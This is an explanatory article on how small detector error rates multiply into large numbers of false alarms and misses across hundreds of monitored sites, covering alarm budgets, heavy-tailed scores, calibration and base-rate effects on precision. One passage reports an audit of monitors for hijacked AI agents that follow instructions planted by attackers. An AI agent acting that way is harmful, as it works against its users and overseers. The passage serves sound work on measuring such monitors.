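# How small detector error rates add up to many false alarms and misses across hundreds of monitored sites

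## What does a detector's error rate measure, and per what unit?

A detector is a device or program that examines data from some place and reports whether an event of interest has happened there. Hospitals use detectors to find epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, chemical plants use them to find faults and cyberattacks in sensor readings, and nuclear sites use them to find intruders at the fence. All of them make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a detection when no event has happened. A false negative, or miss, is an event that the detector fails to detect.

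Developers normally report these mistakes as percentages from a test, and a detector that errs on one test item in a thousand looks very good. Running around the clock at several hundred sites, the same detector would process tens of millions of items a year, of which perhaps half a dozen are real events. At the same error rate, it would make tens of thousands of mistakes a year. The exact number, and how much the mistakes matter, depends on facts that the percentage leaves out, starting with what counts as one item.

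### From data to a flag

Most current detectors are learned, meaning that engineers fit a statistical model to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model gives each stretch of data a score, which is higher the more the data resemble an event or the run-up to one. *CG-MambaNet* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical detector, designed to warn of epileptic seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The detector scores each ten-second stretch of EEG between 0 and 1. It raises a flag if the score reaches a set threshold and stays silent otherwise.

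A decision is the detector's output, flag or no flag, on one stretch of data from one site. A site is one monitored place, such as a plant, a school, a hospital bed or a data centre, and a fleet is all the sites that share a detector. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of decisions on uneventful data in which the detector raises a flag. The detection rate, d, is the share of real events that the detector flags, so the miss rate is 1 − d.

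Two more quantities describe the job and not the detector. The event rate is how often real events occur, in events per site-year. Exposure is how much monitoring takes place, and one can count it in decisions, site-hours or site-years. With these, the expected number of mistakes is

$$\text{wrong flags} = \alpha \times \text{decisions on uneventful data}$$

$$\text{misses} = (1-d) \times \text{event rate} \times \text{site-years}$$

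The expected number of wrong flags is α times the number of decisions, while the expected number of misses is 1 − d times the number of events. Doubling the number of decisions per day therefore doubles the expected wrong flags but doesn't change the expected misses if each event still gets only one decision.

The threshold sets both rates. Raising it lowers α but tends to lower d too, since some real events score only moderately. Chen and colleagues chose theirs with Youden's index, a common rule that picks the threshold with the largest d − α. The rule gives a percentage point of α the same weight as a percentage point of d. That may suit recordings with a seizure every five hours or so, as theirs had, but it's hard to defend when events are rare. At a site with a decision every five minutes and one real event in 50 years, a point of α is about 1,050 wrong flags a year, while a point of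 d is one extra detection every 5,000 years.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026), of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, tested 11 detectors on synthetic cyberattacks against a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop. The study set an upper limit on α before any results were in, then measured how much each detector caught within that limit. Its main limit was 0.1%.

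### Per decision, per day, per year

"99.9% accurate" usually means one error per thousand decisions, but nothing in the phrase rules out one per thousand days or one per thousand patients. A detector in Blakely's study that scores every sample issues a decision every 30 seconds. That makes 2,880 a day, so an α of 0.1% costs about three false alarms a day and an α of 1% about 29. The same sum for slower detectors, all with α at 0.1%, gives very different workloads:

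| One decision every | Decisions per site-day | Wrong flags per decision | Wrong flags per site-day | Wrong flags per site-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 0.001 | 2.88 | 1,051 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 0.001 | 0.288 | 105 |
| 1 day | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.365 |

With the same error rate per decision, a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds produces a false alarm for someone to check about every eight hours, while one that makes a decision once a day produces one about every three years.

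The same conversion can be used to find the α that would keep the workload tolerable. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical manual for sites under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a design goal of at most one false alarm per zone per day, where a zone is the area that one group of sensors covers. If every wrong flag sounds an alarm, a detector that decides every 30 seconds needs an α of 0.035% or less to meet that goal, and one that decides every 5 minutes needs 0.35% or less. A detector that decides once a day would meet it even if it raised a false alarm every day. The goal is usable because it specifies its unit, unlike a requirement for BioWatch, the US programme that samples city air for biological agents.

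Making a detector decide less often gives it fewer chances to raise false alarms, but the speed of the events limits how far it can be slowed. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, point out that a system which predicts the next 24 hours once a day, at midnight, can give at most one minute's warning of an event at 12:01 a.m. Seizures allow even less delay, because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency in its own right. *RobustSeiz* (2026) cites this threshold in explaining why it scores delay as well as detection. The pace of the events therefore largely fixes the number of decisions per day, and α has to be low enough for that number.

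Even within a single study, detectors with the same α can create different workloads. One of Blakely's detectors, a neural network that reads a sliding window of samples, produces about one score for every 20 samples, while another detector scores every sample. With α set to 0.1% for both, the neural network raises roughly a twentieth as many flags.

The detection rate has a unit problem of its own. Blakely's detection rates are per sample, so a rate of 10% means that the detector flagged a tenth of the disturbed instants, and it may still have noticed every disturbance. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) counts per event instead, with a hit whenever the score crosses the threshold at least once within W decisions of the event's start. As a baseline it imagines a monkey that raises flags at random with probability α. The monkey's chance of a hit is

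$$1-(1-\alpha)^{W}$$

Suppose a detector makes a decision every 30 seconds and raises an alarm at random with probability α = 0.1% each time. If any alarm within the window counts as a detection, it will detect 11% of events with an hour-long window and 94% with a day-long one. A vendor could accurately advertise this detector as having "94% detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate", because the first figure is per day-long window and the second is per decision.

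### Flags, alarms and nuisance alarms

People respond to alarms rather than to individual flagged decisions, and one alarm can cover a long run of flags. In industrial practice, an alarm is a signal to the operator of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response, according to the ISA-18.2 standard as quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*.

Counting false positives by window or by alarm can give very different rates. The seizure-warning system of Chen and colleagues averaged the score over the past 60 seconds, started an alarm once the average had stayed at or above the threshold for 30 seconds, and ended it once the average had stayed below for 60. It produced 112.4 false-positive windows an hour but 0.32 false alarms an hour, about 350 times fewer. The lower rate still means nearly eight false alarms a day for one patient, and it comes from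 old recordings, not live use.

An alarm count depends on the rule for merging detections. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on seizure detection in newborns, gives the extreme case: a detector that flags continuously overlaps every seizure, so its detection rate is perfect, yet it may register only one very long false detection. In *SzCORE*, a common scoring scheme for seizure detectors, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) merge detections less than 90 seconds apart but split any longer than five minutes. Under their rule, a detector that flags continuously would collect up to 288 false alarms a day instead of one. They concede that their settings are "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic". False alarm rates also depend on how they are averaged. *RobustSeiz* uses the *SzCORE* scoring software but pools all patients' false positives before dividing by total recording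 time, whereas the *SzCORE* challenge averages patient by patient, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

A false alarm has no real event behind it, whereas a nuisance alarm is one that the detector raises correctly by its own rule, on activity that turns out to be legitimate. *Interior Intrusion Alarm Systems* (Prell, 1978) makes much the same distinction by cause, calling an alarm false if nobody can find a reason for it and a nuisance if the reason is known and harmless. Bowen and colleagues mention that a microwave sensor at a fence will probably detect an animal the size of a rabbit. A more accurate motion sensor would not prevent this alarm, since something did move, and an α measured on recordings without rabbits does not show how often such alarms will happen. Their design goal therefore allows one nuisance alarm per zone per day on top of the one false alarm.

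Usage of these terms varies. Elsewhere in the same manual, Bowen and colleagues treat false alarms as nuisance alarms caused by the equipment itself, while *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, uses "nuisance" for notifications that never met the definition of an alarm. Anyone comparing alarm rates from two organisations has to check which of these each one counted.

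### Why accuracy and the ROC curve say little about rare events

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and when events are rare, almost all decisions are made when no event is happening. At the earlier site, with a decision every five minutes and one event in 50 years, a disconnected detector that never flags anything makes one wrong decision in 5,256,000, an accuracy of 99.99998%. A working detector with α at 0.1% has an accuracy of only 99.9%.

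The effect appears even when events are much less rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) apply a weak classifier with d at 60% and α at 40% to 20 items. When 10 of the items are positive, its accuracy and its precision (the share of its detections that are real) are both 0.6. When five are positive, accuracy is still 0.6 but precision drops to 0.33.

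Dan and colleagues leave accuracy out of their scheme for this reason, and also because nobody can count events that did not happen, such as the non-seizures in a quiet night. *SeFEF* (2025), a framework for scoring seizure forecasts, also excludes measures that require counting correct negatives. *SzCORE* reports false alarms per day instead.

The other popular summary is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots d against α as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Blakely describes this area as the probability that a disturbed sample scores higher than a normal one, counting ties as half.

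*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out that the ROC curve does not change with the ratio of positive to negative cases. This is useful for comparing how well two models separate events from non-events, because the result doesn't depend on how many events the test set happened to hold. But it also means that precision can't be calculated from the curve without the event rate (through Bayes' theorem). *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an example with one positive per hundred negatives. A detector that catches every positive at a false positive rate (α) of 1% has a nearly perfect ROC curve, yet half its detections are false. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015), which concerns predicting future connections in a network, describes the same problem at a larger scale. With millions of nodes,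 precision can be a tiny fraction even when the area under the ROC curve is 0.99.

The area under the curve can also hide poor performance at low α. If the people on duty can tolerate an α of at most 0.1%, only the leftmost thousandth of the plot matters to them. A detector that caught nothing in that strip and everything beyond it would still have an area of 0.999. Blakely's results contain a milder, real case. On one attack that pushed sensor readings outside their normal range, an autoencoder (a neural network that flags data it cannot reconstruct) had an area of 0.97. Yet at an α of 0.1% and the second of four severity levels, neither of the two neural detectors flagged more than 10% of the disturbed samples.

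Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting precision against detection rate instead, which at least reflects how rare events are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the area under that curve is not, in general, a better way to choose between models, and that it can unduly reward improvements for subgroups in which positives are more common. Any such area also includes thresholds that nobody would choose. For someone who has to staff an alarm desk, d at a stated α is more useful, reported with the number of decisions per day and the event rate.

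### The running example

Suppose a fleet has 300 sites and the detector issues one decision per site every 5 minutes. That makes 105,120 decisions per site-year and 31,536,000 per fleet-year. Each site has one real event every 50 years on average, or 0.02 per site-year, so the fleet has 6 a year. The false-positive rate is 0.1% and the detection rate is 95%. These round numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any particular system. In practice, a single detection rate can conceal wide variation between kinds of attack. On Blakely's real plant, at an α of 0.1%, the best classical statistical method flagged essentially every disturbed sample for seven of nine kinds of attack, but 6% or less for the other two.

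Three assumptions simplify the calculations, and later sections relax them. The first is that decisions are independent, so an error at one moment doesn't change the chance of an error at the next moment or at a neighbouring site. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since one brief artefact in an EEG can set off dozens of flagged windows in a row. The second is that all sites have the same α, d and event rate, although false alarms ranged from 0.07 to 0.62 an hour among the 22 patients in Chen and colleagues' main dataset. The third is that each event falls within a single decision, so the detector gets only one chance to catch it.

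For now, each wrong flag also counts as one false alarm. If wrong flags are independent, this overstates the number of false alarms only slightly, because only about one wrong flag in a thousand would be followed immediately by another that could be merged with it.

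## How many false alarms does a fleet produce in a year?

Applied to a whole fleet, the earlier formula for wrong flags becomes

$$\text{false alarms} = \text{sites} \times \text{decisions per site-year} \times \text{years} \times \alpha$$

In the running example, the fleet produces 300 × 105,120 × 1 × 0.001 = 31,536 false alarms a year, or about 86 a day. With 300 sites each making a decision every five minutes, the fleet makes one decision per second, so an α of one in a thousand means a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes. Strictly, the calculation should count only decisions on uneventful data, but six events among 31.5 million decisions make a negligible difference.

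| α | False alarms per day | Per year | Per ten years | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 86 | 31,536 | 315,360 | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.86 | 315 | 3,154 | about 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 3.2 | 32 | 4.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00009 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 97% |

At a false alarm rate of 10⁻³, staff at a single site would hardly notice a problem, because they would get only about two false alarms a week. That is well within the goal of one per zone per day that Bowen and colleagues give for nuclear sites. A desk that receives the alarms from all 300 sites would get about 86 a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 14 hours.

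Clustered errors don't change the expected number of false alarms, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related. If sites have different false-positive rates, using the average rate gives the right expected total. The multiplication is simple, but it requires the true α in live use, which is much harder to obtain.

### What adds up and what compounds

Expected false alarms grow in proportion to exposure, so the tenth year adds no more than the first. People often say that small error rates "compound", but compound growth, as with interest on savings, would make each year's number larger than the last.

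The quantity that does change by repeated multiplication is the chance of having no false alarm at all. If decisions are independent, the chance that n of them pass without one is

$$(1-\alpha)^n \approx e^{-n\alpha}$$

With α at 0.1%, a single site has a 75% chance of going a day without a false alarm, a 13% chance of going a week and a 0.02% chance of going a month. The whole fleet has only a 2.7% chance of going even one hour without one.

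The chance of at least one false alarm is a poor way to describe a large fleet, because over a year it is practically 100% whether α is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Yet an α of 10⁻³ means 31,536 false alarms, while 10⁻⁵ means 315.

The expected count is an average, and actual years will vary around it. With many independent decisions that each have a small chance of error, the number of false alarms closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, unrelated events. Writing λ for the expected count nα, the chance of exactly k false alarms is

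$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Setting k to zero gives back the chance of a period with no false alarms. If decisions are independent and every site has the same false alarm rate α, any probability from the approximation is off by at most α. The approximation also works when rates differ from site to site, as long as they are all small.

A Poisson count with mean λ has a standard deviation of √λ, so it varies less relative to its mean as the mean grows. At an α of 10⁻³, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of 178 and would almost always fall within 2% of 31,536. Daily totals would mostly run from 68 to 105. At 10⁻⁷, the fleet averages 3.2 false alarms a year, with a 4.3% chance of none and a 4.2% chance of seven or more. A manager who saw a year with none and a year with seven back to back might conclude that the detector had broken down, even though its error rate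 had not changed.

### Working back from an alarm budget

An organisation can also start from the number of false alarms that its staff can investigate, which is its alarm budget, and solve for α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{alarm budget}}{\text{number of decisions in the same period}}$$

If the people watching the 300 sites can handle a total of one false alarm a day, α has to be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ or less, about 86 times lower than in the running example. One a week requires 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one a year 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the fleet doubles and the staff can handle no more false alarms than before, each limit halves.

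Statisticians call this division the Bonferroni correction. To limit the total error across m tests to γ, a researcher runs each test at γ/m. Traditionally, γ is the maximum allowed chance of making even one false positive, and it is small, often 5%. For a year of the fleet's decisions, a γ of 5% would require an α of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. Many researchers consider the correction too strict to be practical.

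Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) argue in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability* that the Bonferroni procedure is strict because of the choice of 5%, not because that figure is divided by the number of tests, m. They treat the number being divided, γ, as a limit on the expected number of false positives, which can be set anywhere up to m. Each test of a true null hypothesis (here, each decision on uneventful data) has a chance of at most γ/m of a false positive, and there are at most m such tests, so the expected total is at most γ. The tests don't need to be independent, because expected values add either way. They give the example of γ = 0.6. As a cap on the chance of any false positive, this guarantees only a 40% chance of a clean result, which isn't much use, but an average of at most 0.6 false positives among 40,000 tests is a demanding standard.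 A budget of one false alarm a day is the same procedure with γ set to 365 a year.

This kind of budget holds on average, but not in every period. Gordon and colleagues simulated tests on 1,255 genes and found that a moderate correlation of 0.4 between genes made the standard deviation of the number of discoveries about five times larger. If errors across a fleet are correlated, an average of one false alarm a day could mean several quiet weeks followed by many false alarms in one morning.

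Monitoring, unlike a genetics study, has no end date, so the false-alarm budget must cover a fixed period. A fixed total for the lifetime of the fleet would force α toward zero as decisions accumulate. A fleet operator can allow a higher α at sites where a miss would be worse and a lower one elsewhere, as long as the expected false alarms still sum to the budget.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), a paper on threshold-setting software, notes that a stricter α also means more misses. Some detectors can't meet a strict limit because their scores are too coarse. One of the 11 detectors Blakely tested, a method that infers causal links between sensors, produced only about 11 distinct scores across about 11,500 normal samples, so it had essentially one usable threshold at low α.

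### A budget that needs 6.8 standard deviations

In August 2026, Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, worked through this sum for a proposed data centre in orbit. Turyshev, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, considers a one-megawatt cluster of ten active spacecraft. Each has about 10,000 channels of health data, such as coolant pressures, battery temperatures and memory error counts. Testing all 100,000 channels once a second makes 8.64 billion tests a day, 100,000 times as many as the running example's fleet makes. Keeping purely statistical false alerts to 0.1 a day, or one every ten days, therefore requires

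$$\alpha < \frac{0.1}{100{,}000 \times 86{,}400} \approx 1.16 \times 10^{-11}$$

To turn this into a threshold, Turyshev assumes that noise on a healthy channel follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the system raises an alert when a reading is too far above or below its predicted value. The threshold is then 6.79 standard deviations. Testing ten times a second would raise it to 7.11.

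These thresholds look surprisingly low. Raising the threshold from 3.29 to 6.79 standard deviations, roughly double, lowers α from 10⁻³ to a value about 86 million times smaller. This happens because the tails of a normal distribution thin out extremely fast, and the calculation holds only if the tails of the real noise do the same. If the noise instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has the same general shape but tails that fall off more slowly, a threshold of 6.79 standard deviations would produce about 580,000 false alerts a day. Getting back to one every ten days would take a threshold of 17.8 standard deviations.

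Turyshev doesn't recommend relying on such thresholds alone, mainly because they can hide faults that develop slowly. But the arithmetic applies to any large fleet that allows few false alarms. The required α puts the threshold far out in the tail of the scores, where hardly anyone has data.

### Can a fitted distribution be trusted that far out?

Particle physicists have argued about this for years, because by convention they claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, where the chance that background alone would produce the effect is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, reports that statisticians are very sceptical of the rule, since probability distributions rarely describe reality so far into the tails. Physicists can partly answer this, because many of their measurements are counts of particle events that they have good reason to think are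 Poisson. They have no such theory for systematic errors, such as those from a miscalibrated instrument. Lyons calculates that if those errors dominate and are twice as large as the physicists believed, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one, and the chance that background alone would produce it is about 20,000 times higher. If noise in the orbital data centre were likewise twice as wide as engineers had estimated, one false alert every ten days would become about six million a day.

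Finance has a well-known example of a wrong assumption about the tail of a distribution. During the turmoil of 2007, Goldman Sachs and other banks attributed losses to market moves of 25 standard deviations. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) calculates that if returns were normally distributed, the expected wait for such a day would be about 10¹³⁵ years. It is much more likely that the returns weren't normally distributed.

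The scores of learned detectors can have tails just as heavy. *Sensitivity Limits and Operational Threshold Calibration for DINOv2-based Gravitational-Wave Glitch Characterization* (Cirfeta, 2026) examined a detector of unusual noise in data from LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory. Among 188,142 stretches of 32 seconds, the most extreme score was 41 standard deviations from the mean. Keeping the false-positive rate below 0.01% required a threshold of about 23.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution. The details call for some caution, because the paper gives two incompatible counts of the scores more than 14 standard deviations out, about 9,400 in the text and 181 in a table. Normally distributed scores would have produced none, so either count indicates a tail much heavier than normal.

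A check on two extreme scores suggests why the tail was so heavy. One came from strong ground vibration near the end of the observatory's arm and the other from a gap in the recorded data. Neither came from everyday noise, so no curve fitted to everyday noise could have predicted how often such scores occur. Conditions also changed between sessions, with the standard deviation of the scores ranging from 0.0010 to 0.0073, so the same threshold can give a different α from one day to the next.

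Even a test with an explicit statistical theory can produce more false alarms than expected. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) studies hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated. In a million tests per setting on unmarked text, false positives were much more common than the normal approximation predicted. The remedy was to use more exact tests and stop counting duplicates in the scoring.

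An alternative is to skip the theory and count. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, note that a rule such as "flag any score above 15" has an unknown false-positive rate until somebody compares it with scores from clean data. Their method ranks each new score s among n clean ones:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores} \geq s}{n+1}$$

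Flagging whenever p is at most α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. But p can never be smaller than 1/(n+1), so an α of 10⁻⁷ requires about ten million clean decisions, which the running example's fleet makes in 116 days. An operator who wants at most one false alarm a year, and won't assume anything about the distribution's tail, needs at least a year of clean data from the whole fleet to set the threshold.

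This assumes that all the sites behave alike, so the operator can pool their data. A site whose noise differs from the others' needs its own threshold, and at one decision every five minutes, it would need 95 years to collect ten million clean decisions. Setting a separate threshold for each channel in the orbital data centre would take about 2,700 years.

The clean data also have to come from the same conditions as the data the detector will be used on. In one test on public particle-physics data, Araz and Spannowsky calibrated a classifier on events from neighbouring ranges of particle mass. The classifier's scores varied with mass, and this alone produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations where there was no signal. A fleet operator who calibrates on last summer's data, or on the 20 least troublesome sites, risks a similar error.

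Engineers can use simulation instead of recorded data if they know how the noise arises, but simulation has the same limit. *Fast and accurate false-alarm probabilities for linear detection statistics in Poisson noise* (2026) explains that if the false-alarm probability is α, it takes about 1/α simulated runs before one false alarm is likely to appear. The simulations for wavdetect, a widely used tool for finding sources in astronomical images, were enough to calibrate α down to about 10⁻⁷. The paper replaces the simulations with a direct calculation, which works because the noise in those images is known to be Poisson, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a hospital ward or a chemical plant.

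Engineers often compromise by fitting a curve to only the highest scores and extending it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides the family of curves to use. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2% of scores, as long as there are at least 30 of them. The paper describes the resulting α as a target rather than a guaranteed false-positive rate.

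*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) measures how far actual false-alarm rates can be from such targets. On seven public datasets, it sets thresholds from the fitted tail and counts the flags on normal data held back from the fitting. With a target of 10⁻³, four datasets had rates within a factor of two of the target. The other three had rates of 0.0001, 0.0038 and 0.0121. In the running example, where 10⁻³ means 31,536 false alarms a year, those rates would give between about 3,200 and 382,000. The worst result came from images of handwritten digits with 64 measurements each. The detector flagged 1.2% of normal items and only 1% of anomalous ones, slightly worse than flagging at random. The error also grew as the target shrank, from about four times the target at 10⁻² to 12 times at 10⁻³. The study tested no lower targets, so it gives little assurance to anyone who needs 10⁻⁷.

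### Drift detectors on quiet data

Some commonly used detectors have thresholds that don't correspond to any particular α. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five drift detectors, which compare the data reaching a machine-learning model with a reference sample and raise an alarm if the two seem to differ. The data were about 30,000 records from a census-based income dataset, with 14 features each. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a fresh batch from the same records as the reference, so every alarm was false. Repeating this with five random seeds gave 150 simulated days per setting.

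The worst performer was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins, here ten, and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30:

| Records per daily batch | PSI | Classifier-based detector | Three statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4–0.6 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0–0.2 |
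| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0–0.2 |

The likely cause is sampling noise. With 50 records in ten bins, the expected count is five per bin, but chance alone will often produce three or seven. PSI raised an alarm whenever the index passed 0.2, a standard industry threshold that ignores batch size. Its false-positive rate therefore fell from 100% to about 5% as batches grew, at the same threshold. Even the lower rate, 1.6 false alarms per site every 30 days, adds up to about 5,800 a year across 300 sites checked daily.

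Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the three statistical tests, with some loss of detection. But for all three tests and every batch size, the appendix lists the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction, to two decimal places. The table of detection rates has no corrected results, so it doesn't support the claimed loss. The corrected threshold also looks wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 features is 0.0036 and the paper gives 0.007.

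The uncorrected counts are puzzling too. A test with a 5% false-positive rate should raise an alarm on about 1.5 quiet days in 30, but these three averaged between 0 and 0.6. Both versions may have run with the same threshold under different labels, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The PSI result doesn't depend on any of this, and it's large enough to take seriously despite coming from a single dataset. Bonferroni's guarantee follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever this experiment shows, but it applies only when the threshold is a probability. PSI's 0.2 is a distance between two histograms, so dividing it by the number of tests would make the detector more sensitive and produce more false alarms. To fit PSI into an alarm budget, an operator would first have to measure how often it exceeds 0.2 on quiet data at the batch size in use.

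## When an alarm sounds, how likely is it to be real?

To judge how seriously to take the next alarm, people need to know the detector's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are real. An alarm budget limits how many false alarms they have to check, but precision also depends on the event rate.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem converts the chance of a flag given an event, which engineers can measure in a test, into the chance of an event given a flag. Writing π for the share of decisions that contain a real event,

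$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

The numerator is the share of all decisions that are correct flags, and the denominator is the share that are flags of any kind. In the running example, six of the fleet's 31,536,000 yearly decisions contain an event, so π is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. With d at 95% and α at 0.1%, precision is 0.018%.

In continuous monitoring, π is an awkward quantity, because it changes whenever engineers alter how often the detector decides. It's easier to count alarms over a year:

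$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms per year}}{\text{all alarms per year}} = \frac{\text{events per year}\times d}{\text{events per year}\times d + \text{false alarms per year}}$$

Six events a year produce 5.7 true alarms on average. Setting these against the yearly false alarms worked out earlier gives:

| α | True alarms per year | False alarms per year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
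| 10⁻³ | 5.7 | 31,536 | 0.018% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 | 315 | 1.8% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 | 3.2 | 64% |

The table holds d at 95%, although a stricter threshold would usually lower it. Raising d hardly improves precision, since even a detector that caught every event would have a precision of only 0.019% at an α of 10⁻³. For half of all alarms to be real, α would have to fall to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Fleet size doesn't affect precision. At an α of 10⁻³, a single site would average 105 false alarms and 0.019 true ones a year, which gives the same 0.018%.

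The theorem is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{\alpha}$$

The likelihood ratio, d/α, is how many times more likely a flag is during an event than during quiet. In the running example it is 950, so an alarm is strong evidence. But the odds of an event before the alarm were about 1 to 5.3 million, and multiplying them by 950 raises them only to about 1 to 5,500.

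### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

If half the items in a test set are real events, the odds that an item is real are 1 to 1 before the detector flags it. On such a set, the running example's detector would have a precision of 99.9%.

Test sets often contain a large share of attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, such as agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in the data they read. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal items, 16% to 86% of items were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that they tested themselves caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. About half of its test set was attacks, so about 80% of its alerts would be real. If 2% of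 sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of alerts would be real, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

A precision estimate corrected for the event rate can still be wrong if the harmless items in the test are unrepresentative. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. With attacks still at 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

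A detector that does very well in testing can have much lower precision (the share of its alarms that are real) when attacks are rare. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built for attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. Its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate, was 99.4% on a test set where a third of the items were attacks. From its measured error rates, they calculate that its precision would be 90% if attacks made up 5% of live traffic, 62% at 1% and 14% at 0.1%.

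A change in the event rate can also change which of two detectors looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The main test results suggested that the ensemble was the better choice in practice. But if 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

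### The same alarm at different sites

Precision varies between sites for the same reason. Suppose α is 10⁻⁵ in the running example and all six of the fleet's yearly events happen at ten high-risk sites, an average of 0.6 per site. Every site still raises about one false alarm a year. The fleet's overall precision is still 1.8%, but 35% of alarms are real at the ten high-risk sites and none are real at the other 290.

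Operators rarely know event rates precisely. If a site averages one event every 50 years, its own records are too sparse to estimate the rate. Even six events across the fleet in one year would be consistent with a true average of about 2 to 13 a year. When events are rare, precision (the share of alarms that are real) is nearly proportional to the event rate, so it is about as uncertain as the rate.

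*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of event rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. The paper also suggests checking only high-value moments, such as large money transfers, where attacks are a larger share of interactions, though this leaves all other interactions unchecked.

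### Axelsson's one in 100,000

The best-known argument about precision comes from computer security. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the main limit on an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the level of false-alarm suppression the argument requires with published test results.

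The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

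Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and one security officer, who probably has other duties too. The machines log a million audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the share of records that are intrusive is

$$P(I) = \frac{2\times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\times10^{-5}$$

Bayes' theorem gives the precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate:

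$$P(I\mid A) = \frac{2\times10^{-5}\,d}{2\times10^{-5}\,d + 0.99998\,\alpha}$$

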